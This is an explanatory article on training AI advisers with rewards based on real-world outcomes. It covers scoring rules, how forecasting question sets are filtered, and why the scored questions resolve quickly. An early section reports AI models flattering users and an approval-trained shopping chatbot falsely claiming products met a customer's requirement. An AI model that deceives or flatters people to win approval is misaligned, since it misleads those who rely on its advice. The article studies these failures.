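# Bias toward checkable, fast-resolving questions when AI advisers are trained on outcomes

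## What outcome-scored training is, and which parts of advice it can score

An AI adviser is a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a request, that people consult before making decisions. Late in training, developers shape the model's behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The result depends heavily on where the reward comes from. In approval training, it comes from users or raters, who judge the answer when they read it. In outcome-scored training, it comes from what later happened in the world. A model that put the chance of a cabinet reshuffle at 80 per cent receives a high reward if the reshuffle takes place and a low one if it does not, whatever the reader thought of the answer.

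Outcome-scored training is attractive for advice because people take advice for its consequences. But advice contains more than predictions, and only some of its predictions turn out true or false soon and clearly enough to compute a reward from. Nearly all the direct evidence on how this affects a model comes from systems trained to forecast events, not from advisers in use.

### The trouble with approval

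In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy (the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong) in check. Several changes went out together, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks. It does illustrate a second difficulty: a small trial before the launch had looked good because its users liked the model.

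Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this drift should occur. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of approval training, in which raters compare pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. In their idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, the model at first agrees in 20 per cent of its answers, and agreeing answers get 0.5 more reward than correcting ones. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, so the model then agrees about 40 per cent of the time. If correcting answers get more reward, training reduces agreement.

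Whether selecting for reward increases flattery depends on whether agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or an objection to the model's first answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and on those prompts selecting more strongly for reward also produced more agreement.

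Others object more to when approval is measured than to whether it is honest. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that momentary satisfaction is a poor proxy for long-term benefit. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. *Position* (2026) asks providers to offer an optional mode whose reward reflects downstream results, such as reduced regret or progress towards a user's goals.

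### An early trial on advice, with simulated hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had already tried something close to this. Their main test was a shopping chatbot that could see a table of three products with their prices and features, which the customer had to ask about. In the approval version, an evaluator rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the hindsight version, the customer chose a product and learned whether it met the stated requirement before the evaluator gave a rating. A larger language model simulated the customer, the evaluator and the world. The researchers also computed the customer's true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

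Under approval training, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. One approval-trained model falsely told a customer that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 human participants. Right after the conversation, participants rated the two chatbots almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the approval-trained one and 3.69 for the hindsight-trained one. Once buyers had learned what they had bought, the approval-trained chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 per cent for the approval-trained chatbot and 23 per cent for the hindsight-trained one.

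A chatbot can inflate a customer's expectations but cannot change the product, so a rating given in hindsight depends on the product itself. The trial was not fully outcome-scored training, because a model simulated the outcomes and the reward was still someone's rating. Unlike most real decisions, it also had a table that settled whether each purchase was a good one.

### Scoring a probability

Training on real events needs a rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The most common is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so trainers use the negative of the score as the reward. If a model gives a 70 per cent chance that a parliament will pass a bill, it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bill passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive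 Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives as the baseline a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent and so scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting its true belief. The proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is

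q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only when p = q, so an honest report has the lowest expected score. With a belief of 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5, and 0.30 for a report of 1. Other plausible rules can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest report and only 0.30 for a report of 1.

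The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described Brier scoring as a way to make people report their true probabilities, and said that some other proper scoring rules punish certainty far more severely. One of these is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It falls to negative infinity if the forecaster called that outcome impossible. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment for training and testing forecasting models, includes a warning that overconfidence and reflexive hedging are both penalized.

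### One training step

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete procedure for outcome-scored training. Software freezes a set of news articles at some date and writes a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled afterwards. The model being trained sees only news published by that date and produces four separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. A second language model, which can read later news but does not see the forecasts, determines whether the event occurred, and the researchers discard questions it cannot settle with high confidence. The reward for each of the four answers is its logarithmic score. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then makes above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

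All the events happened before the training but after the model's knowledge cutoff, the latest date its training text covers, so the model could not have learned the answers from that text.

The table shows one step with the Brier score for four invented forecasts. The middle columns give each answer's reward minus the group average. The last column averages them, assuming events of this sort happen 70% of the time.

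| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average over many such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 |
| 60% | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 |
| 70% | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 |
| 90% | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 |

A single outcome can reward overconfidence. When an event with a 70 per cent chance happens, the 90 per cent answer gains the most. The 70 per cent answer comes out ahead only over many questions, which is why this kind of training needs thousands of them (Turtel and colleagues used 5,120). The way rewards are adjusted within a group of answers also matters. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the average reward preserves the direction in which a proper score pushes the forecasts, but that also dividing by the spread of the rewards, a standard step in the original algorithm, can push the model towards the wrong probability.

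*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of five proper scoring rules, states that the reward depends only on the final probability and the outcome, so the reasoning is not scored separately. Training still changes the reasoning, because the update in *Future-as-Label* applies to every word the model wrote before giving its probability.

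The method improves forecasts. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the Brier score of the model in *Future-as-Label* from 0.247, barely better than always forecasting 50 per cent, to 0.179. The experiment did not test whether the model would also give better advice.

No one seems to have found out in practice either. Liang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, deployed chatbots for shopping and other consultancy learned from users' immediate satisfaction. The training in *Future-as-Label* took place offline, and work on feedback from a deployed system was still exploratory. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public account of a deployed adviser whose reward comes from real outcomes, only proposals for one. Companies disclose little about their rewards, so an unannounced case is possible.

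### Which questions have an answer to score against

An outcome can supply a reward only if everyone can agree on what the outcome was. A question is resolvable if a stated source can settle its answer, at a stated date, without dispute. The usual check is the clairvoyance test from decision analysis, which asks whether a person who knew every fact and measurement, past and future, but had no judgement could answer the question without asking what it means. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for organisations that propose questions to forecasters, takes the test from Tetlock and gives an example that fails it, whether the US will decline as a world power. A clairvoyant would need to know what counts as decline. A question that would pass is whether US military spending will be the largest in the world in 2030, according to a named institute.

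Preferring questions that pass risks the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there.

### A question about sanctions

Consider a head of government who asks an AI adviser whether to impose sanctions on a neighbour that is massing troops at the border. A useful reply has at least five parts:

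- (a) an event that resolves within weeks, such as whether parliament will pass the sanctions bill by the end of next month;
- (b) an effect that resolves in five years, such as whether the neighbour's defence budget will by then have shrunk;
- (c) what the neighbour would have done without sanctions;
- (d) how much hardship at home, in fuel prices and lost export jobs, deterrence is worth;
- (e) whether sanctions are the right question at all.

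Only (a) is easy to score. It closely resembles the questions researchers already train models on. One example in the scoring-rule comparison by Turtel and colleagues is whether the US administration would announce, before 1 March 2026, a suspension or end of its 50 per cent tariffs on Indian imports. The model had access to news up to 15 January, and later news reports provided the answer.

The defence budget question in (b) also passes the clairvoyance test if it names a source for the figures, but it takes too long to resolve. The horizon, the time between a forecast and the date its question resolves, was 7 to 90 days in that same comparison. An adviser that had to wait five years for its reward would be obsolete before it could learn from it. According to *Improving judgments of existential risk*, rigorous answers to the most policy-relevant questions may take decades.

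Waiting does not help with (c). Suppose one adviser puts the risk of invasion at 40 per cent without sanctions and 15 per cent with them, while another puts it at 16 per cent without and 15 per cent with. The first adviser's forecasts support imposing sanctions, while the second's imply that sanctions would be nearly useless. The government imposes them and no invasion follows. Both advisers earn the same Brier score, 0.15² = 0.0225, for their forecasts with sanctions. Their forecasts without sanctions, on which they disagreed, cannot be scored because nobody will observe what would have happened.

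The hardship in (d) is not a prediction, and two ministers could accept every forecast in the reply and still vote differently. Whoever wrote a reward for the advice as a whole would have to decide how to weigh fuel prices against security. Liang and colleagues made a similar choice when they scored an unsuitable purchase at −1 and no purchase at 0. That convention is reasonable for a shop, but weighing fuel prices against security is a large part of the head of government's decision.

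The clairvoyant can't help with (e). *Decision Flexibility* (2013), a work on decision analysis, gives the example of a clairvoyant who can tell a gambler how the next coin will land but not whether to bet on horses instead. It distinguishes uncertainty about variables the decision-maker has defined, which a clairvoyant can remove, from uncertainty about things nobody has yet specified, which may matter more. Suppose the neighbour is massing troops because of a water dispute that a treaty could settle. An adviser might forecast the sanctions vote, the currency and the next troop movement almost perfectly, and score very well, without anyone mentioning the treaty.

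## How questions are filtered before training

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast earns the best expected reward whether the question is about a war or a football match. But researchers choose the training questions before the rule is applied, and they need questions whose answers a program can check. Much of the bias towards checkable questions therefore arises before training starts.

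The clearest record of such a choice is for OpenForesight, a public set of questions for training language models to forecast. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) explains how Chandak, Goel and colleagues made the set from newspaper articles. They wanted open-ended questions, which the model must answer without a list of options, because people often fail to list the events most worth foreseeing. One example is who the Ukrainian parliament would confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. They also wanted tens of thousands of questions, far more than people write for forecasting sites.

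### From 248,321 articles to 52,183 questions

The articles came from five English-language outlets and ran from June 2023 to April 2025. *Forbes* supplied 44 per cent of them and the *Hindustan Times* 32 per cent. The researchers took the articles from an archive that Reuters and the Associated Press do not allow to copy their work, so neither was included. A language model read each article and wrote three questions, each with background, a date, a source for checking the answer, and an answer of one to three words taken from the article. A second model then checked and edited the questions.

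| Stage | Questions left | Kept from the stage before | What the stage removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 744,963 | – | – |
| Validation | 295,274 | 40% | Questions the article does not clearly settle |
| Best question per article | 157,260 | 53% | All but one question from each article |
| Leakage repair | 150,500 | 96% | Questions whose text gives away the answer |
| Answer type | 62,279 | 41% | Numeric answers |
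| Date | 52,183 | 84% | Questions that resolved before 2024 |

Only 7 per cent of the questions reached the final set. Validation removed more questions than any other step, usually because the article did not give an indisputable answer. Two in five articles lost all their questions at this step. The model that wrote the questions was instructed to produce only those with a single, certain, short answer, so the counts exclude any questions those instructions kept it from writing. Given an article about whether a ceasefire was worthwhile, a model with these instructions would probably write a question about who signed the ceasefire.

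At the next stage, if an article had several valid questions left, the checking model picked the one whose answer would matter to the most people. Questions that no article could settle never reached this stage, however important they were.

Removing leaked answers has little to do with subject matter. More than 40 per cent of the selected questions contained their own answer. The checking model rewrote those passages, and a text search caught the cases it missed. The date filter is also mostly technical. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained seemed to treat 2024 as the future, so questions about earlier events would presumably have tested its memory.

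The answer-type filter removed more than half of the questions that reached it, although the prompts for writing and validating questions had already ruled out numeric answers. Of the remaining answers, about 45 per cent were people's names and 20 per cent were places. The rest included countries, teams, colours and currencies.

Many of the rejected questions may have been badly written, and the counts do not separate these from important questions that were hard to settle. The 7 per cent therefore does not measure how much of politics the filters exclude.

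### What ambiguity does to the reward

Trainers have a good reason to throw out ambiguous questions, which is that the recorded outcome is sometimes wrong. Suppose the record is wrong with probability η (the Greek letter eta). An event with true probability p then goes into the record as having happened with probability

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η,

and under a proper scoring rule this is the forecast with the best expected reward. If 5 per cent of records are wrong, the best forecast for a certain event is 95 per cent, and for a 70 per cent event it is 68 per cent. The model learns to be timid for reasons that have nothing to do with the events.

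The logarithmic score makes this worse, because a single wrong record can greatly worsen a confident forecaster's score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a simple case where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even a forecaster who knows every true probability gets a better average score by keeping forecasts between 2η/(1 + 2η) and 1 minus that value, where η is the share of records that are wrong. With 5 per cent of records wrong, the limits are about 9 and 91 per cent. In practice, an automated system that some of the same researchers had used earlier settled 1 to 5 per cent of its questions wrongly, and Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, has repeatedly had mistaken or disputed outcomes.

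Yes-or-no questions are noisy for a different reason. A model that reasons badly still has about a 50 per cent chance of being right, and when it is right, training reinforces the bad reasoning. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the model must name one person out of hundreds. Chandak and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer open-ended questions.

The researchers also tested whether filtering helps. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster. Training on 30,000 questions with only the leaks removed made it better, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more. This is good evidence that filtering helps a model answer questions that would survive the filters. It can't show what the model lost on other kinds of questions, because the researchers ran such comparisons on 207 questions that they had made with the same method.

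A model trained only on open-ended questions did not improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the researchers added about 2,000 of those to the final training set.

### Names, bets and counts

OpenForesight excludes budgets, casualty figures and inflation rates, so the bias is not towards whatever can be quantified. Chandak and colleagues set out to forecast discrete events, and they note that much earlier work had concentrated on numbers. The exclusion may also have a practical reason. During training, another language model decides whether the forecaster's answer means the same as the correct one. That works well for two versions of a person's name, but it would give no credit for a figure that was nearly right.

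Questions from prediction markets have a different slant, since these markets offer what their users like to bet on. Ye and colleagues trained their forecaster on 1,028 yes-or-no and multiple-choice events from Polymarket. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of ForecastBench, a test for forecasting models that draws questions from several sites and databases. Of its 914 Polymarket questions, 468 are about sports and 15 about science and technology. Metaculus has more studious users, and of its 722 questions, 18 are about sports and 172 about science and technology. Polymarket also has many questions on cryptocurrency prices, and users of Manifold, a play-money site, ask things like whether they will go to the gym that day. US politics is overrepresented on all of these sites.

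Researchers often filter out the gym questions by keeping only those that attracted enough forecasters. In each month of the second half of 2024, more than half of the questions that resolved on Manifold had fewer than 12 forecasters. According to Paleka and colleagues, a popularity filter also unintentionally discards many reasonable questions, especially ones that resolve quickly.

The databases in ForecastBench show the bias towards numbers most clearly. A record of armed conflict supplies 3,220 of the benchmark's 6,402 questions, and all 3,220 follow one of two templates. The first is whether a country will have more of some type of violent event in a 30-day period than its recent average, and the second is whether it will have more than ten times as many.

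The surviving questions may be about names, bets or counts, depending on where they came from. In each case, someone can settle the answer from a public source without making a judgment call. This describes the bias better than "quantifiable" does, and many serious questions fit it.

### A pipeline that rewrites the question

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built questions to test forecasters, not train them, but their set still shows how question-makers choose. The researchers, who work at the company FutureSearch, started from 2,000 news articles and 500 forecasts of company revenue. Language models with web access drafted several questions for each text and rewrote them in precise terms, which gave 14,073 questions. Further models graded each question on its quality, its clarity and the chance that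 a program could find the answer. The researchers kept only questions with the top grade on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499, or about 11 per cent.

Filtering for checkability can leave many questions that a government would care about. The largest group, 22 per cent of the filtered set, concerns regulation and policy. Others concern court cases, IMF loans, nuclear inspections in Iran and whether Russia or China would openly refuse to apply UN sanctions.

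Bosse and colleagues also list the qualities they looked for in questions. Clear answers and timely resolution are among the primary ones. They treat relevance to decisions as secondary because usefulness depends on who is deciding and in what context. That is reasonable for a general test, but an adviser always serves a particular person making a particular decision, and this ranking makes that person's needs secondary.

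Their rewriting prompt recommends recasting, which means replacing the original question with a more checkable one. For example, it suggests replacing the question of whether China and Taiwan will go to war with whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is much easier to define than "war". The prompt describes staying close to the original question as desirable but gives priority to the quality criteria, which include being able to settle the answer in about ten minutes. Under the recast question, a naval blockade with no missiles would count as no war. This may do little harm in a test of forecasting skill, but it could be a serious mistake for someone who wanted to know about war, and the recasting would have happened before any model trained on the question.

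### Questions written after the event

Chandak and colleagues wrote their questions from articles that already contained the answers. This avoids waiting to learn the answers, but it ties the questions to what newspapers report, which is mostly things that happened. Paleka and colleagues point out that newspapers would report a school closure in Nevada but not that schools in Washington stayed open. Yes-or-no questions written from such articles therefore tend to have the answer yes.

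Questions generated from news articles also tend to be strangely specific. One set that Paleka and colleagues examined includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October. They estimate that more than 90 per cent of the set has this problem, though they call the estimate subjective. News-based sets can also leave out questions that a forecaster could reasonably have faced. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so a program working from the news is unlikely to produce a question about its revenue that autumn, even though someone could reasonably have asked one in 2024.

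Paleka and colleagues tested how much the wording alone gives away by training a small language model from 2021 on part of the same set, without giving it any news. On later four-option questions, where guessing gets 25 per cent right, the model scored up to 80 per cent. It still scored 55 per cent on a new set made with a better model and better prompts. The small model could not have known about the events, so it was probably picking up clues in how the questions were written. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing gets 50 per cent right, it scored only 55 and 59 per cent.

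OpenForesight avoids the tilt towards yes because its questions begin with words like "who" and "which", but they still assume that the event will happen. One example question is which country would face a new 25 per cent US tariff in an announcement by 30 July 2025, and the answer was India. A trade minister in June would first have wanted to know whether any such announcement was coming, which the question assumes. A forecaster trained mostly on questions like this gets little practice at predicting that nothing will happen. The added Metaculus questions give it some, but they make up less than 4 per cent of the training set.

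Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions before the outcomes were known, and 71 per cent resolved no. They generated the questions by 2 October 2025, for events that would resolve between 15 October and 31 December. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no. The share of yes answers also depends on the dates and thresholds a question-writer chooses, so comparing the two sets does not isolate the effect of writing questions in advance. Still, writing them in advance removes the most obvious source of the tilt, although it requires waiting for the answers.

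### The sanctions advice after filtering

In the example of the head of government deciding whether to impose sanctions on a neighbour massing troops at the border, question (a), whether parliament will pass the bill by the end of next month, has the best chance of reaching a training set. A prediction market would list it if enough people wanted to bet on that parliament. Bosse and colleagues could keep it almost unchanged once they had defined "pass" and named an official source. The OpenForesight prompts steer the writing model away from yes-or-no questions, so an article about the vote would more likely lead to a question about which minister presented the bill. The answer would be easy to check but of little use to the head of government.

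Even simple sanctions questions can be resolved incorrectly. One question from Bosse and colleagues was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list by the end of 2025. The answer is in a public database, but the models that resolved most of the questions used ordinary web searches and got this one wrong.

The defence budget in five years (b) fails both sets of rules. OpenForesight requires the answer to be known when the article appears, and it excludes numeric answers. Questions in the other set had to resolve by the end of the year. A question-writer could substitute the neighbour's next draft budget, due in a few weeks, but a draft written during a crisis is weak evidence of the effect of sanctions over five years.

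No article can contain the answer to (c), what the neighbour would have done without sanctions. A newspaper might quote an analyst's opinion, but the OpenForesight prompts exclude estimates. Bosse and colleagues name conditional questions, about whether an outcome will follow if a policy goes ahead, as a promising extension. One of their questions already has a similar form, about whether at least three US states would pay to keep national parks open if the federal government shut down. Such a question can be scored only if its condition comes true, so a forecast for a world without sanctions still couldn't be scored once the government imposed them.

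Official statistics track the hardship in (d) through fuel prices and export jobs, so a market or the pipeline of Bosse and colleagues could use questions about them, while OpenForesight would discard those questions because their answers are numbers. None of the three would accept the question of how much hardship is worth bearing for deterrence. A model trained on the remaining questions could become very good at forecasting fuel prices without any practice at making that judgement, which is what the head of government needed the forecast for.

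The framing problem in (e) is a little different, because the filters allow questions about water treaties. If the two foreign ministers sign one, a newspaper will report it, and a question about which city hosted the ceremony would probably pass every stage of the OpenForesight pipeline. But advice to sign a treaty would be most useful before anyone has proposed one, when there is no article from which the pipeline could make a question.

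## Why the scored questions resolve quickly

A question can pass every filter and still be useless for training because its answer comes too late. If the adviser in the sanctions example has a knowledge cutoff of 1 January 2026 and starts training on 1 October, its trainers can reward its forecast of whether parliament would pass the sanctions bill in March, but they won't yet know the answer to the five-year question about the neighbour's defence budget.

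A training question has to resolve after the cutoff, so that the model can't have memorised the answer, and before training begins, so that there is an outcome to score. The longest possible horizon is therefore the gap between the two dates, which is nine months here. Using older questions doesn't extend the horizon, because the model's training text still runs to January 2026. A question asked in 2021 that resolved in mid-2026 requires forecasting only about six months ahead.

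Stated cutoff dates are also inexact. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November. It then gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. They advise leaving a margin of a few months or counting from the model's release, which is the latest date the cutoff could be, and either choice shortens the window.

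The window is also narrowing, because developers release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster. Paleka and colleagues warn that this leaves fewer questions to test forecasters on, with ever shorter horizons. If developers updated their models' knowledge continuously, testing on past events might become impossible. The same limit applies to training on past events.

### Measured horizons

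Ye and colleagues trained their model on events from Polymarket. The base model came out on 28 July 2025, and the training forecasts are dated from 1 August 2025 to 28 February 2026. The median horizon was 8 days in the training set, 10 days in the set used to choose between versions of the model, and 6 days in the test set. These medians count every dated forecast separately, and the model forecast each training event on 3.9 different dates on average, so the horizon from the first forecast of an event would usually be longer.

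Those dates span about 210 days, so horizons of several months were possible, but short horizons had more possible start dates. In 210 days, a question with a 7-day horizon can start on any of 203 days, while one with a 180-day horizon can start on only 30. If people proposed questions of every length up to 210 days equally often, the median horizon of those that fit would be about 62 days. The actual median is far lower, so the 210-day window only partly explains the short horizons. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what Polymarket lists, since its users have a reason to prefer bets that pay out soon. Forecasting the same event again as its closing date approaches lowers the median further.

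Other researchers describe their training horizons less precisely. Turtel and colleagues used forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025, with horizons "from days to several weeks". Chandak and colleagues gave the model news articles only up to one month before each question resolved. They did this to exclude articles that reveal the answer, but it also sets a minimum horizon for a model that relies on those articles. Some training prompts contained no articles, so the model had to forecast from what it remembered, which could be many months older.

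### Reaching outside the window

Researchers can get longer horizons by using older questions, but the answers may then already be in the model's training text. Chandak and colleagues had to go back five years to collect 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold for a side experiment, partly because many of its markets resolve slowly. Their model's training text probably covers much of that period.

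Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, went back further, using 3,807 training tasks with decision dates from February 2011 to December 2023. They trained two models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to forecast returns on shares in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over 1 to 126 trading days (about six months). The models could look up only prices and news available on the decision date, but they kept what they had already learned about those years before their release in April 2025. The test tasks avoid this problem because they all start after that release. The trained models' scores fell by only two or three points from the first test period to the last, which is some evidence that they had learned more than old prices.

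An older base model would also allow training on questions that take longer to resolve. A model with a 2021 cutoff could train on five-year questions in 2026, but the adviser would start with a 2021 model's abilities. News articles could update its knowledge without improving its reasoning.

Training can shorten horizons even inside the window, because learning the outcome of one question can reveal the answers to others. A model that has learned who won an election also knows who won the primary of the winner's party. Sorting the questions by date prevents this leak, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it teaches the model to forecast only over shorter horizons. By the time the model reaches a question about December, it has learned what happened up to November. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order. But they made their design choices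 on questions from a single month, so this is weak evidence about long forecasts.

### Questions that can resolve early in only one direction

Long deadlines cause a more serious problem when trainers collect questions before the deadline has passed. Suppose trainers ask whether each of 1,000 border disputes will lead to fighting within five years, and every dispute still peaceful at the start of a year has a 10 per cent chance of turning violent during it. A question can resolve "yes" as soon as fighting starts, but it can't resolve "no" until the five years are over.

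| End of year | Resolved "yes" | Resolved "no" | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 2 | 190 | 0 | 810 |
| 3 | 271 | 0 | 729 |
| 4 | 344 | 0 | 656 |
| 5 | 410 | 590 | 0 |

A trainer who collects the resolved questions after one year gets 100 disputes, all of which ended in fighting. The best forecast on that set is 100 per cent, but only 41 per cent of all 1,000 disputes end in fighting. Over the full set, a forecast of 100 per cent would get a Brier score of 0.59, much worse than the 0.24 for a forecast of 41 per cent. Statisticians call such data censored because observation stopped before some of the outcomes occurred.

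A second group of 1,000 similar disputes has a deadline of one year. By the end of that year, 100 have resolved as "yes" and 900 as "no". A model trained on the resolved questions from both groups would learn the correct forecast of 10 per cent for one-year questions but a wrong forecast of 100 per cent for five-year questions. A test made up of one-year questions would not reveal the error, and if a head of government asked about the next five years, the model would forecast that war was certain.

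Paleka and colleagues found questions of this kind in sets for testing forecasters. The wording determines which answer an early resolution implies. Before 2026, the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could resolve only as "no", so a model tested in 2025 can infer the answer from the date and the fact that the question has resolved, without any information about her health. One set covered questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including some with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8 per cent of its questions had resolved early. In another set, at least 10 per cent were trivial to answer for someone who knew when they had resolved.

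These shares of test questions are modest, and they don't measure how much censoring distorts training. But if a set has few long-deadline questions, its overall share can be low even when most of those questions resolve the same way.

Discarding questions that are hard to settle, as Turtel and colleagues do, may be a less visible form of censoring. News of a strike is probably easier to find than proof that no strike took place, so this step could remove more "no" answers than "yes" answers. They do not report a count that would show whether it did.

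Paleka and colleagues propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed. This removes the bias, but it also excludes long questions. All 1,000 five-year questions about border disputes, for example, would be excluded until the end of the fifth year. Questions about events with a fixed date, such as a scheduled vote or a football match, avoid the bias because either answer can be confirmed on the same day, which gives trainers another reason to prefer them.

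Another approach, common in medical research, is to use each case for as long as someone has observed it. After one year the trainer would score only the first year of each dispute, with 100 "yes" and 900 "no". The model could learn the 10 per cent yearly risk, which would give the five-year figure of 41 per cent if the risk stayed constant. If the risk rose to 30 per cent from the third year, the true five-year figure would be 72 per cent, and the model could not learn that from the first year's outcomes.

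### Evidence on longer horizons

Training a model on questions that resolve quickly might still make it a good long-range forecaster if the skill carried over. Paleka and colleagues caution that success at short horizons may not predict success at longer ones, citing research on financial returns. Direct evidence from language models is limited.

Ye and colleagues compared a model trained on several forecast dates per event with one trained on a single date per event. On a version of the Brier score for questions with several options, which runs from 0 to 2, the model trained on several dates did better by 0.017 on forecasts made within three days of the event, 0.035 at three to seven days, 0.051 at one to two weeks and 0.072 beyond two weeks. Training on several dates therefore helped most on the longest forecasts. But both models had practised at a range of horizons, forecasts made further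 ahead have more room for improvement, and the longest category includes everything beyond two weeks.

Chandak and colleagues tested their forecaster on questions with deadlines as late as 2028. Nobody knows most of the answers yet, so they measured whether the forecasts were consistent with one another. For example, the probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 100 per cent. One measure estimates how much a bettor could gain from the contradictions, and another allows for random noise in the forecasts. The main text reports that training improved these measures by 44 and 19 per cent, while the detailed results in the appendix show improvements of 15 and 4 per cent. The appendix also shows that consistency between an event and its opposite worsened by 46 and 37 per cent.

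Consistency is a weak substitute for accuracy. An adviser who gives a 90 per cent chance of invasion and a 10 per cent chance of no invasion is consistent but may be badly wrong. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier work in which consistency correlated strongly with forecasting performance. Researchers can measure that correlation only on questions that have already resolved, so it may not hold for questions with much longer horizons.

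In the stock study, Guo and colleagues scored each forecast from 0 to 100 against the actual price move. A forecast in the wrong direction gets 0, and one in the right direction scores higher the closer its size is to the actual move. A forecast of a 3 per cent rise scores about 75 if the price rises 5 per cent. The researchers counted horizons of 1 to 10 trading days as short and 21 to 126 as long.

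| Model | Short horizons (232 tasks) | Long horizons (164 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3, no training on these tasks | 48.9 | 57.4 |

These figures do not show that training on outcomes improves short forecasts at the expense of long ones, because they compare the trained 30-billion-parameter model with GLM-5.3, a different model from another developer, and not with the same model before training. Guo and colleagues report that training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's overall score from 27.4 to 54.7, but they do not split the earlier score by horizon, so training may have helped short and long forecasts equally.

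GLM-5.3 may also have had an unfair advantage. It came out on 14 August 2026, after the last test forecast date of 30 June, so its training text could include some of the outcomes. Its average score was about 64 in the first two test periods and 28 in the last. A simple rule that predicts recent price trends will continue scored about 42 throughout, so the last period was not harder for every method. GLM-5.3's score would fall like this if it remembered older prices, although other explanations are possible.

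The study also does not test whether skill carries over from short horizons to long ones, because about 48 per cent of the training tasks already had long horizons. Much of the training did not score the model on outcomes. The larger model first imitated worked examples written by another model that knew the answers, which raised its score from 27.4 to 46.3. Rewards based on actual returns added the remaining 8.4 points.

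The scores also come from tasks that the researchers selected, partly by looking at the outcomes, because the evidence available at the time pointed towards what happened. When they included all 412 candidate tasks from the last test period, the larger trained model's score for that period fell from 54.2 to 35.2, still the highest of the six systems compared. The comparison across horizons shows that a model trained to forecast up to six months ahead can predict share prices almost as well at the long end of that range as at the short end. It doesn't show how well the model would answer a five-year question about a defence budget.

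A cleaner experiment would train one model only on questions that resolve within weeks, then compare its forecasts on questions that take a year or more, before and after that training. Researchers could run this test today on a model with a cutoff in early 2024, if they used only questions whose deadlines had already passed.

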